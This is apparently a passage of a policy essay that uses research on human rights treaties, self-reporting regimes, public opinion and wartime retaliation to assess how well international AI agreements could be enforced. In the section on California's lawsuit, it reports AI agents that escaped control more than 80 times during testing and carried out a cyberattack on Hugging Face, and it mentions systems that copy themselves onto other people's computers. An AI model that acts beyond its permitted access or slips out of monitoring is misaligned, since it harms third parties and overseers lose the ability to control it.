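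Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, used scores that correct for changes in monitoring and found that ratification was associated with more respect for human rights. His method estimates a government's true conduct, which researchers can't observe directly. It lets the standard for a good score in the annual reports change from year to year, but assumes a constant standard in other sources, such as records of mass killings that historians compile in hindsight. This is a reasonable way to separate worse conduct from better monitoring, but the results depend heavily on the assumption of a constant standard. If governments replaced massacres with torture in secret prisons, the corrected scores could overstate how much they had improved.

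Fariss's correction also creates a problem. His scores improve over the same decades in which ratifications increase, so the two will rise together even if neither affects the other. Adam Chilton and the legal scholar Eric Posner used Fariss's scores and warned that researchers can mistake long-term trends for treaty effects. Posner reported in *Do human rights treaties make a difference?* that the apparent benefits of the women's convention and the torture convention disappeared from their results once they accounted for trends over time.

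Their result weakens Fariss's, but it doesn't restore the earlier finding that members behave worse. It also leaves open the possibility that a treaty changes what people everywhere expect of governments, including governments that never joined. That benefit would be very hard to measure, because comparisons between members and outsiders would miss it and a statistical control for the worldwide trend would remove it.

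### Do treaties screen or constrain?

The best-known argument about selection began with a study of commitments to the International Monetary Fund. Under Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement, a country can promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. In 2000, Simmons found that countries that had made this promise imposed fewer restrictions, even after she controlled for the obvious alternative explanations.

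Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the promise mostly identified countries that would have kept their payments open anyway. The IMF's staff encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before committing themselves, and much of what made a government ready to do so, such as political will, does not appear in any dataset. Using a statistical model that tried to account for these unobserved factors, von Stein found that the commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

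Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered von Stein in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They agreed that selection was a real problem, but pointed out that a treaty can both screen which states join and constrain those that do. They also objected that von Stein's model needed strong assumptions about the distribution of the unobserved factors. When they used matching instead, they found that much of the original effect remained.

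In matching, the researcher pairs each country that joined a treaty with one that didn't but had a similar income, level of democracy and past record, then compares what the two did next. This prevents Denmark from being compared with North Korea, and it makes the result less dependent on the exact form of the regression.

Matching can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. Suppose a new justice minister persuades the cabinet both to ratify the torture convention and to dismiss the worst police chiefs. In the data, the country may look identical to a neighbour that did neither. Torture will then fall after ratification, and researchers who use matching will credit the treaty with the minister's work. Matching can also make a treaty look worse than it is, if a government ratifies because it is planning a crackdown and wants cover.

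Daniel Hill applied matching to three UN treaties in 2010. He found that the women's convention was associated with better rights for women, but found no such benefit for the torture convention or the covenant on civil and political rights. In 2013, Yonatan Lupu tried to get closer to governments' hidden preferences. He used countries' decisions to join many treaties to estimate how willing each was to make commitments, then compared countries with similar estimates. He too found an improvement under the women's convention and no significant effect for the other two. This is a clever way to infer intentions from behaviour, but a general willingness to join treaties is still a poor guide to specific plans, such as what a minister intends to do about the police next year.

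The *Human Rights Treaties Project*, a re-analysis of Hill's work, stated its causal assumptions and tested how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn each result. The treaties generally showed no causal effect, and the exceptions were highly sensitive to hidden factors. So even the result for women's rights, probably the best supported in this literature, could reflect changes that were already under way. According to *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties*, these obstacles have led scholars to start using experiments instead. Experimenters cannot, however, assign governments to treaties at random.

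### Vaccinations and the children's convention

The Convention on the Rights of the Child is especially difficult to study because every UN member except the United States has joined it. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (Reinbold 2019) therefore focuses on the treaty's first few years, comparing less developed countries that joined in 1990 with others that did not join until 1993 or later.

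Reinbold used a method called synthetic control, which compares each early joiner with a weighted average of late joiners. For Ghana, for example, the weights make the average resemble Ghana in the late 1980s in population, income, foreign aid, democracy and the outcome he was studying. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between Ghana and this average after 1990. He did this for 41 early joiners when he studied vaccination and 43 when he studied child deaths.

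Over the first three years, vaccination rates rose by about 4 to 5 percentage points more in the early joiners than in their comparisons. Reinbold estimated that this meant five to seven million more vaccinated children a year. Infant and child mortality also fell more in the early joiners, by perhaps one or two deaths per 1,000 births, but this difference was not statistically significant. A health ministry can raise vaccination rates fairly quickly, whereas child mortality also depends on nutrition, sanitation and mothers' health.

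Reinbold also tried the methods that earlier researchers had used and found no consistent effect with any of them. He had good reason to distrust one method, which matches each early joiner with its single nearest equivalent. When he used it to study the tuberculosis vaccine, Turkey was the match for 25 of the 42 countries. Comparing each early joiner with a blend of several countries makes the result less dependent on events in any one of them.

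His own estimates still deserve some caution. The estimated effect on measles vaccination was about zero in 1991, one point in 1992 and eleven points in 1993, which looks more like noise or the effect of an unrelated campaign than the gradual influence of a treaty. UNICEF was running a worldwide immunisation drive at the time, and governments that worked closely with it may have been quicker to ratify. The result also conflicts with a 2022 meta-analysis that associated the children's convention with the most harmful effects of any treaty, according to York University.

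Djibouti's experience suggests that a treaty also needs money and expertise behind it. Djibouti joined in 1990, but in 1999 its coverage for four basic vaccines was still only 23 to 26%. The government then worked with UNICEF, the World Health Organization and the World Bank to refit clinics, train staff and run a national immunisation programme. By 2003 coverage had reached at least 63% for all four vaccines. Ratification alone had evidently not been enough, although it may have helped to bring in this support.

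### High compliance can mean that a treaty required little

Legal scholars and political scientists draw very different conclusions from cases like Djibouti's. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. Governments negotiate the text, so it should suit their interests, and breaking it takes a deliberate decision that officials would often rather avoid. On this managerial view, most breaches happen because the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the money, skills or control to do what it promised, or change takes time. Clearer rules, regular reviews and technical help should then work better than punishment.

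George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that this reasoning had its own selection problem. States may comply without any threat of punishment because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. Downs and colleagues called a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently than they would have without it. Deeper treaties give states more to gain by cheating and require larger penalties to prevent it.

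In its simplest form, a self-interested government keeps its promise when

*G* ≤ *p* × *L*

where *G* is what it would gain by cheating, *p* is the chance that others find out, and *L* is what it would lose if they did. If *p* × *L* is 10, governments will keep a promise that costs them 3 and break one that costs them 30. A researcher who looked only at treaties of the first kind would find excellent compliance and might conclude, wrongly, that penalties are unnecessary for treaties of the second kind.

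A treaty with a higher compliance rate can produce a smaller benefit. Suppose 100 governments would each inspect five AI laboratories a year without a treaty. If a treaty requires six inspections and every government complies, it adds 100 inspections a year. If it instead requires twenty, and only 40 governments comply while the rest continue to do five, the compliance rate is 40% but the treaty adds 600 inspections a year.

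The torture convention fits neither account very well. It requires a great deal of a government that relies on torture, yet such governments have joined. The inequality can explain this. When *L* is close to zero, a government can accept a demanding rule because it doesn't expect to be penalized for breaking it, which is close to Hathaway's view that governments lose little by ratifying. Chayes and Chayes conceded part of this. In a passage that Hathaway quotes, they called human rights "an extreme case of the time lag between undertaking and performance", and they accepted that some governments join without meaning to comply. Lack of capacity may explain why a government can't stop poorly trained police from beating suspects, but it doesn't explain why a government orders the beatings.

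Both views are useful for AI, though for different commitments. Many governments have no staff who could test a frontier model, and experts still disagree about what a good test is, so a failure to test properly might well result from limited capacity or ambiguous requirements. But a government that wanted the lead its rival had given up would have much to gain by breaking a limit on large training runs, and neither technical help nor clearer wording would reduce that gain. Good compliance with an agreement to exchange testing methods would therefore be poor evidence that the same governments would keep a training limit.

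### Governments that report on themselves

Governments send treaty committees reports on their own conduct every few years, and it is easy to be cynical about these reports. When states were drafting the torture convention in the early 1980s, some argued for a committee with wide powers because "self-policing by states has not been entirely successful", but others resisted.

The evidence is more favourable than one might expect. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) collected data on the reports states submitted to the Committee against Torture, and found that taking part in the process was associated with less torture and inhumane treatment. They argue that reporting works mainly by informing people at home. They found evidence that campaign groups write "shadow reports" disputing the official version, newspapers cover the committee's criticism, and legislators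 take up the subject.

In a companion article, *The Proof Is in the Process*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) traced other ways reporting might help. Officials who repeatedly explain their country's conduct to foreign experts may come to accept the standards. Ministries have to gather information they never had before, and they learn from it. Courts and other bodies can use the committee's comments to develop the law. According to Penn Law's *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, the pair found that periodic review changed policy on women's rights too.

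Selection is also a concern here. In an earlier study, Creamer and Simmons found that more democratic governments, especially new democracies, tend to submit better reports. A government that has just replaced a dictatorship may write a frank report and close the secret prisons for the same reason. In that case, some of the improvement that follows good reporting would have happened without it. The shadow reports and press coverage make it more plausible that reporting contributes to the improvement, but they don't show how much.

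If Creamer and Simmons are right about how reporting works, an AI agreement should copy more than the requirement to file reports. The incident channel between the United States and China will give voters, journalists and rival laboratories nothing to use unless the two governments publish some of what passes through it. A company's safety report on its own model would be more like a state report under the torture convention if it came at fixed intervals, experts could question the company in public, and employees and outside researchers could submit their own accounts. Developers will rightly want to keep some details of dangerous failures secret, but they could still publish what kind of failure occurred and what they did about it.

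Fariss's work is a reason to read these reports with caution, because a country that sets up a good reporting system will record more AI incidents, at least at first, even if its AI systems become safer. If other governments treat the larger number as evidence of bad conduct, they will punish countries for reporting honestly. An agreement could reduce this problem by defining an incident precisely and keeping the definition fixed for several years. It could also have reviewers reassess old cases whenever the definition changes, so that the figures are comparable.

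### AI promises that mainly protect people at home

Some AI commitments closely resemble human rights promises. A government might agree not to use AI to track its critics, or not to let officials deny people benefits or bail based on the output of an untested system. The Paris Call's promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers is similar, since the people it protects are mostly employees in the country that made the promise. If a government breaks such a commitment, other governments have little to gain by objecting. The record on torture suggests that ratification by a repressive government would mean very little.

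Pre-release testing and incident reporting deal with both domestic and cross-border harms. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may do most of its harm in the country where a company released it. But the same company may sell the model in fifty other countries, and a flaw that lets criminals attack power grids would endanger all of them. Foreign governments have a much stronger reason to care about tests for such flaws, so an agreement might do better to specify those tests in detail and leave more consumer protection to national law.

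Limits on training and bans on systems that copy themselves onto other people's computers are the AI rules least like human rights treaties. They are meant to prevent harm that could easily cross borders, and a rival that breaks a training limit may also gain a military or commercial advantage. Other states therefore have a direct interest in detecting a breach, which they mostly lack when a government tortures its own citizens.

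Even when the harm would stay within one country, the comparison with torture may be too pessimistic. Torture can help a government keep power, and its victims are often the government's opponents. A serious AI accident would hurt supporters as well, and could damage the economy and the armed forces. A government that believed in the danger would have its own reasons to prevent an accident, much as it has reasons to vaccinate children. An agreement might then help most by providing expertise and a regular deadline. But not all governments believe in the danger, and a leader who expects to gain from a powerful model this year may accept a risk that would mostly fall on a successor.

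## Do voters and courts hold governments to their treaties?

Voters and courts sometimes hold a government to a treaty, but only if they find out about a breach and have some power over the officials responsible. In surveys, people in democracies usually want their own governments and foreign armies to obey international law. But many Americans will accept the killing of foreign civilians if it saves American soldiers.

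### How a treaty enters domestic politics

Other governments have little reason to punish a state for mistreating its own residents. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons therefore looked for enforcement inside the country, among the people a treaty is supposed to protect. She described three ways ratification could help them.

A treaty can put a subject on the political agenda. A government that has never thought much about child soldiers can stay silent without seeming to oppose reform, but once a treaty on the subject is open for ratification, silence looks like opposition. The treaty also gives legislators one text to vote on, when they might otherwise have split their votes among several bills. Simmons expected this agenda-setting effect to matter most where a president has little control over the legislature's timetable, because presidents do control treaty negotiations.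 The effect is limited to governments that already favour a reform but would not have made time for it.

Ratification can also give judges a rule to apply, depending on the country's constitution. In the Netherlands, a treaty overrides any statute that conflicts with it. In many common-law countries, judges cannot enforce a treaty until parliament has written it into national law. The United States enforces some treaties directly, but when it ratified the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights, it declared that the main articles were not "self-executing", which means courts cannot enforce them unless Congress legislates.

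Judges must also be independent enough to rule against the government. According to Simmons, Israel's Supreme Court held that "moderate physical pressure" during interrogations broke the country's obligations under the torture convention, but that parliament could still authorise it by statute. Legislators who wanted it to continue would have had to vote for it in public.

Finally, a treaty can persuade people that a campaign is worth the trouble. Simmons gives the example of indigenous women in Hong Kong, who did much better at claiming property when they based their case on the women's convention than when others could dismiss it as a family squabble. A government that ratifies a treaty also accepts its rule in public, so ministers can less easily call the demand unreasonable.

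Simmons expected people to campaign for a right when the value they place on it, multiplied by their chance of winning it, is high. Suppose the value is 10 in a dictatorship, 6 in a country in transition and 1 in a stable democracy, where people already have most of their rights. If the chances of winning are 2%, 40% and 90%, the expected gains are 0.2, 2.4 and 0.9. Treaties should therefore do the most good in countries in transition.

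### The evidence from changing regimes

Simmons examined fair trials, religious freedom, the death penalty, torture, girls' schooling, child labour and several other outcomes. She found that practices improved after ratification, especially in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Her case studies show how ratification can lead to such improvements. In Chile, for example, Augusto Pinochet's government ratified the torture convention, and later governments used it to hold him accountable.

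These are also the countries where selection is hardest to rule out, because they often reform their police and courts in the same years that they ratify treaties. In *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2012) called the overall evidence "pretty compelling" but not final. That seems right for the case studies but a little too favorable for the statistical evidence, because results in this field often change with the method.

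Simmons's later work with Richard Nielsen does weaken one rival account, Hathaway's suggestion that governments ratify because other countries reward them for taking the position. Simmons and Nielsen found virtually no evidence that ratifying the torture convention or the covenant on civil and political rights brought more aid, trade or investment. They also read 3,625 daily press briefings by the US State Department and found that it ignored ratifications completely. If foreigners take so little notice, the reasons for ratifying are probably domestic. Simmons found, for instance, that autocrats were more likely to ratify towards the end of their time in power, which would let them please critics at home and leave the consequences to a successor.

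Simmons also found, with Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg, that countries that had ratified the covenant later wrote constitutions that resembled it more closely than their old ones had. Both the treaty and the constitutional text were associated with better practice. When a promise appears in both, people have more than one forum in which to challenge a breach.

### Courts can only enforce what someone can prove

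Geoff Dancy and Kathryn Sikkink found that countries with specific treaty commitments had much more human rights litigation in their national courts. Hunjoon Kim and Sikkink had earlier found that such litigation was associated with better conduct. These correlations don't show that courts caused the improvement, because a country whose prosecutors are willing to charge a general has probably changed in other ways too.

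Yonatan Lupu's *Best Evidence* (2013) explains why courts help with some rights more than others. He found that the 1966 covenant improved respect for freedoms such as speech, assembly and religion, but he found no such improvement for torture and political killing. Banning a newspaper is a public act, but a government that tortures a prisoner controls the building, the guards and the records, so even an honest judge may never see enough evidence to convict anyone.

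American courts have enforced the laws of war against a president in wartime. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled that the military commissions George W. Bush had created to try prisoners at Guantánamo Bay violated both US military law and the article on civil wars that all four Geneva Conventions share. The ruling meant that Bush needed permission from Congress, but it left Congress free to grant it. Within four months, Congress had authorised new commissions and barred people from invoking the conventions as a source of rights in lawsuits against the government.

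### What people say in surveys

Survey experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher randomly chooses who is told about a treaty. Between 2005 and 2011, Simmons surveyed students and faculty at the University of Illinois, and people attending international relations conferences in the United States and Colombia. She asked whether their country should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if this made it harder to collect intelligence. Half also read that the torture convention, which their country had ratified, outlawed such abuse. Reading this raised the share answering "yes" from 56% to 67% among the Americans and from 37% to 50% among the Colombians. People who go to such conferences probably care more about treaties than most voters.

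Geoffrey Wallace's *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013) used a broader sample of American adults and varied the kind of legal commitment. Support for torture fell when respondents learned that international law forbade it. How binding the commitment was made little difference, while precise rules and third-party enforcement made more. In 2016, however, Chilton and Mila Versteeg found that neither the argument that torture violates international law nor the argument that it violates the US Constitution had a statistically significant effect on Americans' support for it. A bare majority of respondents who saw neither argument supported torture.

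People also judge foreign armies by whether they obey the law. In 2019, researchers gave 2,009 Americans, 2,051 people in France and 2,198 in Britain a description of an imaginary civil war abroad. Each respondent read that the government's forces were either "following" or "violating" international laws on how to fight, and one of the same two statements about the rebels. The table shows average approval of how each side was fighting, on a scale from 0 to 1.

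| | Government violates the law | Government follows the law | Rebels violate the law | Rebels follow the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| France | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Britain | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

These are large differences for a change of one word. But every group was told who was obeying the law, so respondents may have been rewarding compliance, punishing violations, or both. They were also much less willing to support military action than to express approval. Good conduct by the rebels raised Americans' support for sending troops to help them from about 8.5% to 16%, and support for military intervention did not rise much above 17% in any group.

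In a 2024 follow-up survey of 549 Americans, approval of a foreign government depended more on whether it obeyed the law when American interests were involved. Compliance raised approval from 0.35 to 0.55 among respondents who read that the war mattered a great deal to American security and trade, and from 0.43 to 0.53 among those who read that it mattered little. But the respondents were judging how foreigners fought, so obeying the law put no American soldiers at risk.

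### Why voters forgive some breaches

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked respondents to choose between two ways of ending a hypothetical war with Iran. The United States could continue a ground invasion, losing an estimated 20,000 more soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48% preferred one that would kill 2 million. Support rose to 67% for a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000.

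Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery replied in 2020 that most Americans do believe it is wrong to target civilians, and that their answers depend heavily on how researchers word the question and whether legal and ethical concerns come up first. Both findings can be true, because a president who wanted to bomb a city would talk about the soldiers it would save, and somebody else would have to bring up the law. The voters would also include those soldiers and their families but not the foreign victims.

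Voters' concern for their own soldiers' lives may help explain why democracies in Morrow's data behaved better after ratifying treaties but also ran most of the large bombing campaigns. Abusing a prisoner rarely saves a soldier in any way that voters can see, while bombing often replaces a ground attack that would put soldiers at risk.

Surveys also overstate the pressure on leaders, because the researcher tells every respondent about the breach, while real governments hide breaches, deny them or find lawyers who call them legal. Voters also weigh many issues at once. Photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq became public in April 2004, and President Bush won re-election that November. Some of his voters surely disapproved of the abuse but cared more about something else. But domestic pressure can also appear outside election results. In October 2005, the US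 Senate voted 90 to 9 to ban cruel treatment of detainees.

### Public concern about AI

Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

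Respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them, so these results may not show strong support for a safety agreement. A government that broke a training limit would say that it had to stay ahead of a rival that was cheating, and the research on bombing suggests that many voters would find this argument persuasive. The poll also found that 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, yet few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Voters who are angry about a breach can't do much at an election if they don't expect the other party to behave better.

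### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts may provide more pressure than elections. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its experimental agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which legislators did not write with AI in mind. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising monitoring and secure testing that it did not provide, and that it broke its own internal policies. OpenAI said that it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

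If Bonta wins on the claim that OpenAI misled people, voluntary promises could become more useful than they look. A company that signs the Paris Call and tells customers it supports independent evaluation might face a similar suit if it turned evaluators away. But companies would then have a reason to make their promises vaguer, and the Paris Call is already vague enough to make such a suit difficult.

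The suit also shows how hard it is to get evidence. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing Bonta's investigations. If a state attorney general with subpoena power can't get a full list of incidents, a campaign group has little chance.

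Bonta is a Democrat, but two Republican attorneys general have also acted. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the same attack in August, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states demanding answers. Officials in many states can therefore investigate a company even when the White House would prefer to leave it alone.

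Companies can also challenge laws in court. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to reveal their training data, arguing that the data are trade secrets and that the law is unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). Developers would probably make the same arguments against disclosure rules in an AI treaty.

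All of these cases concern companies. If the federal government itself broke an AI agreement by secretly training a military model, state consumer law would be of little use, and the government could try to withhold the evidence as a state secret. The Senate could also declare the treaty non-self-executing, as it did with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Supporters of an agreement should therefore pay as much attention to the American law that implements it, especially the rules on who may sue and what a developer must hand over, as to the treaty.

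### Would anyone notice a technical breach?

War crimes leave bodies and witnesses, and newspapers report them. In the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, between 28% and 55% of articles about the war in six leading American, British and French newspapers contained legal terms, although the researchers' search would also have counted words such as "lawmaker". A data centre that uses twice the permitted compute for a training run looks like any other data centre. The violation may harm nobody outside the company, and the public would probably learn of it only from an employee or an inspector.

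Even a breach that reaches the press may be too technical for voters to judge. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's new AI safety law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. Few readers could have worked out who was right. The Hugging Face attack was much easier to understand because it had a victim, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from that victim.

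Lupu's findings suggest that writing rules whose breach is easy to prove would be a partial remedy. An agreement could require developers to publish a signed notice before every training run above a certain size, and a report by outside testers before every release. A journalist can check whether a report exists without understanding it. A court could penalise a developer for failing to file one without deciding whether the model was dangerous. A developer could still lie in the notice, but an employee who knew the truth would then have a specific false statement to expose.

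This would work much better in some countries than in others. The United States, Britain, France, Canada and Japan all have AI developers, courts that can rule against the government and newspapers that can report a breach. China has many of the strongest developers outside the United States, but its courts answer to the Communist Party. In 2017 its chief justice publicly rejected judicial independence as a false Western ideal. Reporters Without Borders ranked China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025, compared with 57th for the United States. On Simmons's theory, treaties help campaigners least in stable autocracies.

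Chinese leaders may still care about public anger after a visible AI accident. But a Chinese citizen who discovered a secret training run could not safely publicize it or sue. China would learn about some American breaches from American newspapers and court filings, while the United States would need another way to find out about Chinese ones. American opponents of an agreement could reasonably object that it would bind the United States more tightly than China.

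## When does the threat of retaliation keep both sides to the rules?

Fear of an enemy's retaliation can sometimes hold a government to a treaty when its own voters and courts can't. If both sides hold prisoners, each has a reason to feed the other's. The threat works best when the victim would notice a breach quickly and could respond in kind, leaving the violator worse off than if nobody had broken the rule. It works badly against a government that expects to win before the other side can retaliate, which is a serious problem for limits on AI training.

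### Expectations on the battlefield

Morrow, who rated compliance in a century of wars, also built a model of why soldiers and governments comply. In his draft chapters, two soldiers from opposing armies meet once. Each decides whether to break a rule before learning what the other will do. For example, one might fake a surrender, and the other might shoot a man who has his hands up. The table shows what the first soldier gains or loses.

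| | Enemy keeps the rule | Enemy breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier keeps the rule | 0 | −*V* |
| Soldier breaks the rule | *T* | −1 |

If both soldiers keep the rule, neither gains nor loses. If both break it, each loses 1. If only one breaks it, that soldier gains *T*, for temptation, and the other loses *V*, for vulnerability. Morrow assumes that temptation varies from person to person, and that some soldiers wouldn't break the rule even if they were sure of getting away with it.

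Fear that the enemy will cheat can make even these soldiers break the rule. Suppose *T* is −1 because killing a harmless prisoner would trouble a soldier's conscience, and *V* is 3. If one enemy in five cheats, the soldier loses 0.6 on average by keeping the rule and 1 by breaking it, so the soldier keeps it. If half of them cheat, the average loss from keeping the rule rises to 1.5 while the loss from breaking it stays at 1, so the soldier breaks it.

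The same two armies could therefore mostly follow the rules or break them widely, depending on what their soldiers expected at the start. In the Pacific, some Japanese soldiers raised white flags to lure Americans into the open, and American troops began to ignore white flags and stopped taking prisoners. Morrow thinks treaties help partly by settling soldiers' expectations before the fighting starts.

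Expectations matter less where *V* is small. A soldier loses little when the enemy loots a village, so he does not need to loot in self-defence, and the enemy faces no immediate penalty for looting.

### The temptation to cheat near the end

Morrow's model of governments treats a war as a series of battles that continues until one side gives up or loses its army. Breaking a rule can improve a side's chance in the next battle, but it also has costs. Leaving retaliation aside, it pays when

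*p* × (*W* − *L*) > *c*

where *p* is the improvement in the chance of winning, *W* and *L* are what the side's position would be worth after winning or losing the battle, and *c* is the added cost.

Suppose a breach raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points and carries a penalty of 3. Early in the war, *W* − *L* might be only 20, because a side that wins today must still win many more battles. The breach then gains 2, which is less than the penalty. When one more victory would end the war, the difference might be 60, and the same breach gains 6, twice the penalty. A side close to victory also has less to fear from retaliation, since the loser may soon have no army to carry it out.

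A government that would gain from breaking the rules on the first day of a war has no reason to wait. Morrow therefore expected most first breaches to come early, and any late ones to come from the side about to win. He was right about the early ones. A state had about a 15% chance of breaking a given rule within the first month, and a little over 40% within the first year.

The evidence doesn't support the prediction that a side close to victory will start breaking the rules late in a war. Morrow found only nine cases in which serious violations began after at least a year of war, and in none of them was the violator clearly winning. In five, the fighting was roughly even. Iraq began using mustard gas while Iran was gaining ground. Nine cases are too few to refute the prediction, but it still rests on reasoning rather than evidence.

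Morrow also examined 17 serious early breaches that his statistics had not predicted, and judged that in at least 11 of them the violator stood to gain even if the victim retaliated. France seized German merchant ships at the start of the First World War, when the British navy was keeping German warships in port. Japan used poison gas widely in China from 1937, and the Chinese army had none. Morrow found only seven cases in which a government seems to have deliberately chosen not to answer frequent major violations, which suggests that moral restraint is a poor substitute for the power to retaliate.

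### How quickly must the answer come?

In war, retaliation usually comes fast. Morrow estimated that once one side had broken a rule, the other had about a five-in-six chance of breaking it within five days, though some of these violations may not have been retaliation. A textbook repeated game, though much simpler than any real rivalry, shows why speed matters.

Two governments play Morrow's soldiers' game over and over. One of them cheats and gains *T* in every round until the other notices, after *k* rounds. From then on both break the rule for ever, which costs the violator 1 a round. Each government values the next round at *d* times the present one, where *d* is between 0 and 1. Cheating is then worth

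*T*(1 + *d* + … + *d*ᵏ⁻¹) − (*d*ᵏ + *d*ᵏ⁺¹ + …) = [*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) − *d*ᵏ] / (1 − *d*)

Keeping the rule is worth 0, so restraint holds when this expression is no greater than 0. That happens when

*d*ᵏ ≥ *T* / (1 + *T*)

The table gives the longest delay, in whole rounds, at which the threat still deters cheating.

| Gain from cheating (*T*) | *d* = 0.8 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
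| 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 21 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | never deters | 1 | 2 |

If *d* is 0.9 and *T* is 1, the victim can take up to 6 rounds to respond and still deter cheating. The violator gains 4.7 before the response and loses 5.3 after it, both valued at the start. With a seventh round, the gain would exceed the loss. If *T* is 3, the victim can take only 2 rounds to respond.

A low *d* can mean that a leader is impatient or that the contest may soon be over. A government that saw a one-in-five chance of the race ending each round would have a *d* of 0.8 at most. The victim's loss, *V*, doesn't appear in the formula, so telling a rival how badly a breach would hurt the victim can deter the rival only by making retaliation more believable.

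### False alarms

The formula also assumes that the victim never mistakes innocent conduct for a breach. If each round carries a 2% chance of such a mistake, the chance of getting through 50 rounds without one is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If retaliation lasts for ever, an agreement that both sides kept perfectly would probably collapse anyway.

In war, soldiers often break rules against orders and bombs often miss, and the enemy can't easily tell either from deliberate policy. Morrow calls this problem noise. A government that reacts too strongly to it may start a feud neither side wanted, but if it never reacts, the enemy has little reason to discipline its troops.

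Shorter punishments reduce the damage from mistakes. With *d* at 0.9 and *T* at 3, four rounds of retaliation are enough to make a one-round breach unprofitable. If the victim takes two rounds to notice, the retaliation has to last twelve, so slow detection also makes mistakes more damaging. Both punishments would need to be somewhat longer to allow for false alarms, which make restraint less valuable.

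Governments have sometimes kept retaliation limited. In October 1942 Germany shackled more than a thousand British and Canadian prisoners because raiders at Dieppe had tied the hands of captured Germans. Britain and Canada shackled German prisoners in return. Neither side moved on to anything more violent. Britain and Canada removed the shackles in December, and Germany followed about a year later.

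### Germany's prisoners

Prisoners of war are a good test of retaliation because each side can mistreat the other's captured soldiers. In German camps, about 4% of Western prisoners and about 57% of Soviet prisoners died. Morrow attributes the gap to reciprocity, since the Western powers had committed to treating captured Germans decently and the Soviet Union had not.

Some of the record supports him. With some deadly exceptions, Germany kept Jewish soldiers from the British and American armies alive in ordinary prisoner-of-war camps while it was murdering millions of Jewish civilians. Fear for the Germans in Allied hands was probably part of the reason.

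The eastern front fits less well. Two weeks before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, its high command ordered troops to shoot captured Soviet political officers, so the order can't have been a reply to anything Soviet troops had done. In July the Soviet government offered, through Sweden, to observe the Hague rules on prisoners if Germany did the same, but Germany refused. When Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of military intelligence, objected to the treatment of Soviet prisoners, Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel replied that such objections belonged to a chivalrous idea of war, and that this war was about destroying an ideology.

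Ideology probably explains most of the killing of Soviet prisoners, but German leaders' lack of fear of retaliation may explain why nothing restrained it. They expected to defeat the Soviet Union within months, and a government that expects a quick victory has little reason to worry about its own captured soldiers. By the time the Soviet army took a large number of prisoners at Stalingrad, most of the Soviet prisoners who would die in German captivity were already dead.

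*Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?*, Geoffrey Wallace's study of wars between states from 1898 to 2003, argues that states are much more likely to abuse prisoners in drawn-out wars of attrition or when they are trying to conquer territory. A conqueror has its own reason to kill captured soldiers, who could later lead a resistance. In 1940 the Soviet Union shot more than 20,000 Polish officers and other captives, partly to prevent such resistance.

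Wallace's data give stronger evidence that governments retaliate than that the threat of retaliation restrains them. States whose own soldiers suffered abuse were clearly more likely to abuse prisoners themselves. States also treated prisoners somewhat better when both sides held some, but this result narrowly missed even a lenient test of statistical significance.

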